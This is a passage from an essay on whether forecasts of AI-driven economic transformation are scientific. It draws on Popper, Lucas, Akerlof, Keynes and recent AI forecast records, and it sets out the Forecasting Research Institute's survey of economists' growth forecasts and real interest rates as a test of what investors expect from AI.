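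Popper's distinction between laws and trends applies to forecasts of speed. Laws hold everywhere, while trends can change or reverse when the conditions behind them change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought a trend needs an explanation and can't support a prediction by itself. The doublings in chips continued only because engineers kept having new ideas, and whether AI keeps improving may depend on ideas that researchers haven't had yet. That is a good reason to be less confident, but it doesn't rule out forecasting, because someone can give a trend a 70 per cent chance of lasting another five years without claiming it is a law.

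Popper also explained why astronomers can predict eclipses. They combine laws of motion with the present positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon, and the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive enough for the predictions to hold. He thought modern society was not such a system. An economy approaching full automation would be even less like one, because the change would have no precedent.

His argument allows conditional forecasts. In the same preface he wrote that people can test economic theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. He could therefore have accepted as scientific a forecast of what full automation would do to growth, but not a prediction that full automation will arrive by 2036.

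Some defenders of Marx say that he described tendencies, which need not prevail. Mises Wire mentions this objection and sets it aside. Musk's defenders could also say that he is describing tendencies, but a tendency with no speed or date is compatible with almost anything that happens.

### When people change their behaviour

A conditional forecast is useful only if the relations behind it still hold once the condition is met. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) explains why they may not. Economists at the time used large models, fitted to past data, to predict the effects of new policies. Robert Lucas objected that the equations summarised people's decisions, and that those decisions change when expectations change.

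One of his examples is household spending. Suppose people spend 90 per cent of any income they expect to last and save whatever they think is temporary. In the past data, a third of the variation in income was lasting and two thirds was temporary. An economist who compares spending with income will find that people spend 30 cents of each extra dollar:

0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3

If the government then announces a permanent payment of $1,000 a year, the economist will predict $300 of extra spending, but people will spend an extra $900. The estimate was right for the old data, and forecasts based on it might have stayed accurate until the payment began. This is why Lucas thought that success in short-term forecasting was no evidence that a model could predict the effects of a new policy.

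Growth models of full automation have this problem because economists take the saving rate from societies where many people save for when they stop earning. That reason would disappear if nobody had a job, and Musk already tells people not to bother saving. With robots that never wear out, an economy that grows by 30 per cent a year when people save 20 per cent of its output would grow by only 7.5 per cent if they saved 5 per cent.

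Saving could also rise. Erdil and Besiroglu note that AI might make investment more profitable and shift wealth to people who save a lot. But people who expect to be much richer later may want to spend more now.

Lucas's argument is only about decisions. In a footnote, he treated changes in technology as a separate reason for equations to drift. His argument therefore applies directly to saving, but only by extension to the elasticity of substitution or to how fast research runs into diminishing returns, which could change under full automation even if nobody's expectations did. In either case, economists lack data from the kind of economy they want to predict.

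Lucas thought economists could make conditional forecasts if they modelled how people's decisions depend on the rules they live under, and if people knew what those rules were. Lottery winners and heirs who live on dividends offer some evidence about how people without wages might save, but it is limited because they live in an economy where nearly everyone else works.

### Too few accelerations

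Forecasters have only two large accelerations to learn from, the start of farming and the start of industry. With so few cases, their conclusions depend on how they count.

Growth has accelerated twice in the roughly 10,000 years since farming began, which suggests a chance of about 2 per cent per century of another acceleration. One could also count doublings of output instead of centuries, on the theory that larger economies produce more new ideas. By Hanson's doubling times, output doubled about nine times while people lived by hunting, about eleven times under farming, and perhaps eight times since. Two accelerations in 28 doublings give a chance of about 7 per cent per doubling. Another century of 3 per cent growth would bring just over four doublings, and so a chance of about 27 per cent.

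Both figures come from the same two accelerations, which are too few to show which way of counting is better. Neither acceleration involved machines that could replace human thought, so even a perfect count might be a poor guide to AI.

### Fitting curves to progress

Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mainly philosophical. They think people disagree less about the technology than about how history works.

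In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology, which he later extended to thought. By 1909 he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" no later than 2025. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people could be surer of a coming technological singularity than of the processes that would cause it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that progress in each technology eventually levels off, but says that another technology always follows and improves faster. He expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s.

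Theodore Modis, who supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's 2005 book, thinks the same record is the middle of an S-curve, which rises fast and then flattens. But the curve he fitted to internet use in 2005 levelled off at about 72 per cent, a figure he said was only notional. Fisher and Severini point out that about 92 per cent of Americans now use the internet.

Kurzweil and Modis could disagree about the same data because an S-curve looks exponential at first. When an ordinary S-curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential curve it started on, and errors in historical data are often larger than that.

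Fisher and Severini call people who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Both camps have to answer three questions, and Fisher and Severini think science can't prove any of the answers:

- Can something non-biological be intelligent, and could we tell?
- How far ahead does it make sense to predict technology?
- Will innovation outpace the bottlenecks it runs into, keep level with them or fall behind?

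They conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden, because transformationalists need favourable answers to all three. They also warn that the belief could be self-fulfilling, since companies and governments that think advanced AI is inevitable will race to build it first.

Their history is a good warning against trusting a curve because it fits, but the rest of the argument is weaker. Proof is the wrong standard for a forecast, since nobody can prove what next week's weather will be, and evidence does bear on their questions. For example, they cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which helps to show whether bottlenecks are growing faster than innovation can overcome them. Sceptics need evidence too, because expecting another century of ordinary growth also means extending a trend. And a transformation doesn't require exponential progress for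 ever. If machines became able to do most jobs and then stopped improving, robots that build robots could still multiply output.

Some of the sceptical evidence has also held up poorly. Fisher and Severini cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 argument that AI can't do better than people by learning from people, and a warning that models would get worse as they trained on text written by other models. AI had already beaten the best human Go players after learning only from games against itself, and it has since solved mathematical problems that no person had solved. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed is hard to reconcile with the claim that models are generally getting worse.

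The two camps fit forecasters who are unsure poorly, even though Fisher and Severini allow for strong and weak versions of each. Davidson, for example, gave a substantial chance both to explosive growth and to growth slowing down.

### What a model can teach without predicting

A model can be useful even if nobody can test it as a forecast. Sugden defends this view in *Credible Worlds* (2000), using George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market.

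In the model, owners know how good their cars are, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. If quality is spread evenly from zero upwards, the cars on sale are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though each car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides.

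Real people do buy used cars, and Akerlof proposed no hypothesis that data could refute. Sugden still thinks the model shows something true about real markets, such as why sellers offer guarantees. He compares it to a realistic novel, whose characters never existed but behave as real people might. The step from the model to the world is inductive, like expecting Cleveland to resemble other industrial cities. We can be more confident in it if the result holds when the simplifying assumptions change, and if the assumptions fit with each other and with what we know about causes.

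Growth models are useful because they show that someone who expects 30 per cent growth from robots must also expect cheap machines, enough saving and few weak links. A model can also supply a counterexample. Trammell's economy of food and string quartets proves that measured growth can slow while people become better off, whether or not that economy resembles ours.

Sugden's defence gives less support to growth models as predictions of the effects of full automation. Akerlof could point to insurance and credit markets that already looked somewhat like his model, but no existing economy looks like a fully automated one. The growth models' predictions also depend heavily on whether some essential tasks will always need people.

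### Five working tests

These arguments suggest five tests of whether a forecast of economic transformation is scientific:

1. The forecaster gives a date and an outcome that people can measure.
2. The forecaster states the conditions, including what would excuse a failure.
3. The forecaster gives a probability.
4. Researchers have tested the mechanism somewhere else.
5. The forecaster names early signs that rival forecasters don't expect.

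Conditions matter because one failed prediction rarely refutes a theory. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They found Neptune where the calculation put it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out that if they hadn't found it, they could have blamed the atmosphere or a belt of asteroids. Someone whose forecast of explosive growth fails could likewise blame regulation, a war or the statisticians, unless they had said beforehand which conditions would excuse a failure.

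A probability makes it possible to score the forecast. A common method counts the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between that number and the probability, so lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, someone who gave it 80 per cent scores 0.64, and someone who gave it 10 per cent scores 0.01.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus built a growth model in which advances in computing eventually make growth accelerate sharply, and asked what early signs people should see. Two of his six tests, as summarised in the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, are whether productivity growth is speeding up and whether capital's share of income is moving towards 100 per cent. Productivity growth was slowing, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His data are too old to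 show what recent AI has done, but economists can run the same tests again.

### The tests applied

The forecast that money won't matter in 2036 has a date but no measurable outcome, because it could mean that goods will be free or that everyone will have plenty of money. Musk named one event that would excuse a failed forecast, a catastrophe such as nuclear war. He called an age of abundance the most likely outcome, which could mean a probability of 90 per cent or, if there are many alternatives, 20 per cent. His mechanism has worked for digital files and tap water, but not for land.

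Musk's prediction of deflation by about late 2028 is easier to test, but deflation wouldn't distinguish the future he predicts from others. Prices can also fall in a slump, and they could keep rising during a boom in output if a central bank created enough money to meet a 2 per cent inflation target.

Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast, which puts even odds on explosive growth by the end of the century, does much better. They define explosive growth by official statistics, provided that the statistical agencies work at least as well as those in rich countries do now and include new products. GDP could still leave out much of what people gained, but economists could probably agree on whether growth had passed the threshold.

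The single figure covers both widespread automation and the growth that follows, so it doesn't show how much a delay in AI should lower the odds. The score is also hard to learn from, because a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens, and if growth never explodes, the forecasters won't get their score until 2100. Economists have measured parts of the mechanism, such as the returns to research, but only where people did most of the work. Erdil and Besiroglu give extrapolating beyond such conditions as one of their two reasons for caution.

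Economists could use spending on AI to test such forecasts before 2100. Nordhaus thought the key question was how easily information can replace ordinary inputs. If it replaces them easily, AI's share of spending should grow as AI gets cheaper. If weak links dominate, the share should eventually shrink, as the share of income going to computers did after 2000. Economists would have to separate the effect of cheaper AI from the effect of AI taking over new tasks.

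### Rewriting Musk's forecast

Musk's forecast conflates three different futures, so testing it requires choosing one of them. The outcomes below are for the United States in 2036.

| Version | Measurable outcome |
|---|---|
| Nobody needs to earn a living | Every household without earnings or savings can afford what the median household bought in 2026 |
| Most goods are free | Households get at least half of their consumption without payment |
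| No money or prices | Households get at least 99 per cent of their consumption without payment, and nobody has a limit on their total |

Consumption here means the goods and services that households bought in 2026, weighted by what they spent on each that year. Weights from 2036 wouldn't work, because households would spend nothing on free goods by then, and the free share would always come out as zero. Goods that people have to queue for, or can have only up to a quota, don't count as free.

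The fixed list leaves out anything invented after 2026. A survey could cover part of that gap by also asking people whether they had gone without something because they couldn't afford it. If most said yes, money would still matter, even with everything on the list free.

The thresholds are hard to meet. Housing accounts for roughly a third of American household spending, so if people still paid for their homes, three quarters of everything else would have to be free for half of the total to be free.

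A version of the forecast that could be proved wrong would read: "Unless a war or other disaster first cuts American output by more than a tenth, there is an 80 per cent chance that in 2036 American households will get at least half of what they consume without payment." The 80 per cent is a placeholder taken from what Musk said in 2024 about a future without jobs. He would have to supply his own figure for this forecast.

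Musk could also forecast the free share for 2031, when he thinks AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence. An economist who expects ordinary growth would put it close to zero. If Musk put it at 20 per cent, people could start to check which forecast was right five years early.

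## How forecasts of growth and of AI have fared

In his essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes forecast that by 2030 living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high as in his own day, and that people would work about fifteen hours a week. The first forecast has already come true, but people still work far more than fifteen hours a week.

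Keynes's forecast of a four- to eightfold rise in a century implied growth of 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. By the mid-2020s, real GDP per person was between four and five times its 1930 level in Britain and more than seven times in the United States. Keynes relied mostly on compounding, pointing out that capital growing by 2 per cent a year would multiply seven and a half times in a hundred years. He also trusted that the slump then under way would pass.

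Keynes also made his forecast conditional on no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War followed, and the American population has nearly tripled. Most people would still credit him with being right, although neither condition held.

American workers now average about 1,800 hours a year, or 35 a week. Germans, who work less than almost anyone else in the rich world, average about 26 a week. Keynes's fifteen-hour week equals 780 hours a year.

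Americans could have afforded the 15-hour week that Keynes predicted. Someone who worked 15 hours instead of 35, and earned proportionately less, would still have about three times the average income of 1930. Most people chose more income over shorter hours, partly because there were new things to spend it on, such as antibiotics and air travel, and partly because they were competing with each other for things like homes in desirable areas. Higher pay also means that workers give up more income for each hour they take off, and few employers offer a 15-hour week. People did gain free time through longer education, longer retirement and less housework.

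Keynes correctly forecast how much economies would produce, but people have not come to feel they have enough as soon as he expected. For Musk's forecast to come true, both the growth in output and the feeling of having enough would have to arrive in a tenth of the time Keynes allowed.

### The year 2000, seen from 1967

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000* in 1967. Their main economic projections were "surprise-free", meaning that they extended existing trends. The standard projection was that American output per person would nearly triple between 1965 and 2000, growing by about 3 per cent a year. It actually grew by about 2.4 per cent a year, to 2.3 times its 1965 level. The projected level for 2000 was about a quarter too high, although the annual growth rate was off by little more than half a percentage point.

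Growth had been unusually fast in the 1960s and slowed in the 1970s, the kind of change a surprise-free projection leaves out. The two men also placed the Soviet Union in the second-richest group of countries in 2000, but it no longer existed by then, and they badly underestimated China. They had sensibly warned that thirty-three years without surprises would themselves be very surprising, but they gave no probabilities, so nobody can say how wrong they were by their own standards.

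Like Keynes, they overestimated how much leisure people would have. They described an America with a four-day week and thirteen weeks of holiday, or about 1,100 working hours a year. The actual figure in 2000 was over 1,800.

Both growth forecasts did fairly well because growth in rich countries stayed fairly steady, so their success doesn't help us judge whether AI will change that. The failed forecasts about leisure are more useful here, because forecasters twice expected rich people to stop wanting more, but both times people kept working to buy more.

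### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Recent forecasts of AI have mostly erred in the other direction, underestimating progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and not by much. Anyone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to eighteen would have done well.

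| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd, more bullish than most: AI scores 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Todd, again above average: 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: by the end of 2026, AI completes tasks that take a person three hours, with 80 per cent reliability | Reached in April 2026 |
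| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters: AI assists with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7 per cent |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

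These errors are less independent than they look in the list. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd says his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so progress beat nearly every benchmark forecast at once. The record may therefore reflect one big mistake counted many times, and it can't establish that forecasters will always underestimate progress.

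An older forecast about AI expected change too soon. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that within five years computers would read scans so well that the profession of radiology would disappear. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation of the error. Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed radiologists. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked people and only interpreted scans. By Hinton's count, regulators have approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans, and projections still show the number of radiologists growing.

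Hinton expected the technology too soon and misjudged demand. People wanted more scans once scans became cheaper, much as they had wanted more goods than Keynes expected.

### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which, during 2027, AI learns to do all of a company's programming and then improves itself to superintelligence. The group has since revised its forecast dates several times, both earlier and later.

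In December 2025 the AI 2027 project moved its forecast dates back. Its new model put superintelligence in 2034, and the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said events seemed "somewhat slower" than the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent.

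By April 2026, forecast dates were getting earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident.

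The sharpest revision came less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. The term means an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50 per cent. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also puts the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

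Their main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. From this they calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4 per cent.

They then tried several simple methods. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the inputs. Extending what employees say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the new estimate, the median was February 2027. The methods broadly agree, but most extend recent trends at the same few companies, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3, which would make the case for 2027 much weaker.

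Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the group has moved its forecast in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks people should have changed their minds months before METR's report, because the companies had been saying much the same thing.

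The group is at least responding to evidence, since it has moved its dates both earlier and later. But its central estimates have moved by years within a single year, so they could easily move again.

None of these milestones is a forecast of growth.

### Right about AI, right about GDP

Most forecasters, including Todd and the people who were most wrong about AI's capabilities, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

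In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Richard Hanania uses the absence of the expected growth and job losses as an argument against the AI industry. He accepts that the industry's forecasts of fast progress have been correct, and says this makes the absence more puzzling.

The AI industry's size partly explains why its sales can beat every forecast without much visible effect on GDP. Even if all of the $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic take in each year came from American customers, it would be a third of 1 per cent of American GDP, which is about $30 trillion. Doubling that revenue would add about a third of a percentage point to one year's growth. Revenue leaves out spending on data centres and whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. If sales kept doubling every year, they would pass 10 per cent of today's GDP in about five years, and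 the effect would then be easy to see.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough survey on the question. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it collected forecasts for the American economy from 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average, and experts were paid $100 an hour.

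The survey described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

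On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. AI experts gave the rapid scenario 16 per cent, superforecasters 13 per cent and the public 18 per cent.

Respondents then forecast growth, first based on everything they believed and then assuming rapid progress. The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth. The figures for 2030 and 2050 are averages over the preceding five years.

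| Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 80 per cent interval for the last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3 to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5 to 7.1% |

The typical respondent thought growth had a 10 per cent chance of falling below this interval and a 10 per cent chance of exceeding it. No group's median was close to 30 per cent.

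Economists mostly attributed their caution to how long new technology takes to spread. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports in its summary of the survey that some doubted a developed economy could keep up double-digit growth, because none ever has. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles.

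The economists didn't expect a universal high income either. Given rapid AI progress, their median forecast for the typical household's income in 2050 was $100,000 in constant dollars, 24 per cent more than in 2023. Their growth forecasts imply that GDP in 2050 would be about 2.3 times as large as in 2025. They expected labour's share of output to fall from 55 to 45 per cent, but total pay would still nearly double. The income and growth forecasts are consistent only if most of the gain goes to people with incomes well above the median. Some economists may have extended two old trends without comparing them.

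### Can growth stay modest if AI can do nearly everything?

The obvious objection to the survey is that 3.5 per cent seems far too low for a world in which machines do most work as cheaply as people. The American economy last averaged that rate over a decade from 1992 to 2001, when the internet was the new technology.

Peter McCluskey took part as a superforecaster and was shocked by the results. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), he reports that in a sister survey he forecast growth of 32 per cent a year between 2030 and 2050, with an 80 per cent interval of 11 to 85 per cent. He thinks many of the other answers are too low by a factor of about ten. He argues that human-level AI has the same effect as very fast population growth. He also thinks the usual delays in adopting technology will matter less once AI can start and run new companies, because those companies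 needn't wait for old ones to change.

His own forecast would make the economy about 250 times as large in twenty years, so it also needs a great deal to go right. Modest growth is possible even with full automation. At the costs in today's national accounts, an automated economy that invests a fifth of its output would add only about 3 per cent a year to its stock of machines. But growth would stay that low until 2050 only if machines hardly improved or got cheaper for twenty years, while AI did years of research in days. It is hard to believe that this is the most likely outcome.

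The economists have two better defences. First, the scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents could assume that laws or public resistance would keep people from using it. Second, the question about 2050 covers only the late 2040s, and one economist wrote that growth could be much lower by then if the boom came between 2040 and 2045. McCluskey doubts growth would fall back to normal, since the supply of workers would no longer limit it.

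The survey may also have encouraged caution. Its website prominently displayed past growth rates, and Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have stuck too closely to them. They sent 4,866 invitations to experts and got 121 usable responses. McCluskey suspects that the busiest people at AI companies, who see the most progress, were the least likely to spend a day on a questionnaire. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, but correcting for this barely changed the growth forecasts.

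Evidence of faster AI progress would change these forecasts less than one might expect. The survey ended nine months before METR's report, so economists might now put the probability of rapid progress much higher than 14 per cent. But even when they assumed rapid progress, their median growth forecast for 2030 rose only from 2.5 to 3.3 per cent.

Karger and colleagues also broke down the variation in economists' forecasts for 2030. About 84 per cent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 per cent from disagreement about growth at a given level of AI, and only 0.3 per cent from disagreement about how far AI would advance. The division between the last two figures is imprecise, because two economists could both assume "rapid" progress and imagine very different machines, especially by 2050.

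### The test from interest rates

Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are another way to gauge what people expect from AI. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlin proposed this test in 2023 and developed it in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now and may want to borrow. If many people think this way, lenders become scarce and real rates rise. Fear that AI will kill everyone has the same effect, because people who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. Low real rates are therefore evidence that neither expectation is widespread.

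Economists usually write the relation as

real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth of spending

Impatience is how much less people care about each later year, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Suppose impatience is 1 per cent and θ is 1. If everyone is sure that spending will grow by 2 per cent a year, the real interest rate is 3 per cent. If everyone is sure that spending will grow by 30 per cent a year, the rate is 31 per cent.

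Interest rates rise much less when explosive growth is only a possibility. In one possible future, growth stays at 2 per cent for ten years and then runs at 30 per cent for twenty. By the end, people would spend about 230 times as much as today, so the payment from a thirty-year bond would be worth almost nothing to them. Buyers would therefore value the bond mainly for what it pays if growth stays ordinary. With the same values for impatience and θ, a 10 per cent chance of the boom raises the bond's yearly rate by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 50 per cent chance raises it by 2.3 points, and an 80 per cent chance by 5.3.

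Chow, Halperin and Mazlin found that real interest rates tend to be higher when and where people expect faster growth. Because rates were low at the time, they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within thirty years.

One objection is that the gains may go to a few people. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down. People who think only capital will matter after full automation will also want to own more of it now, but they would probably sell bonds to buy shares, which pushes bond rates up. New goods could also weaken the test. If people can buy extra years of life through future medicine, a dollar may still be worth a lot to someone very rich.

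Traders could also be wrong. A person who bets against bonds because they expect a boom collects most of the winnings once the boom has already made them rich, so they have less reason to bet. Chow, Halperin and Mazlin reply that the bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds. That is true, but it requires those investors to notice the boom coming in time, and over the past 18 months professional forecasters mostly haven't done so.

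At the end of 2025, inflation-linked American government bonds paid about 2 per cent above inflation over ten years and roughly 2.5 per cent over thirty. Ten-year rates had been about as high in the mid-2000s, when hardly anyone was thinking about AI. They had risen a long way from below zero in 2021, but central banks had raised rates to fight inflation and governments were borrowing heavily. Borrowing to build data centres may also push rates up, whatever people expect of growth in the 2030s. Real rates near 2.5 per cent are compatible with a 10 per cent chance of explosive growth, but hard to reconcile with most investors thinking it likely.

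### Growth so far

Over the five years to 2025, American GDP grew by 2.4 per cent a year, according to the official data that Karger and colleagues gave their respondents. Output per hour of work grew by 1.9 per cent a year, and total factor productivity by 1.0 per cent. In the late 1990s, computers and the internet may have added about 0.65 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity.

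Most official and private forecasters expect growth to slow a little. Karger and colleagues collected nine baseline forecasts of annual growth for 2025 to 2029. Eight are between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8 per cent.
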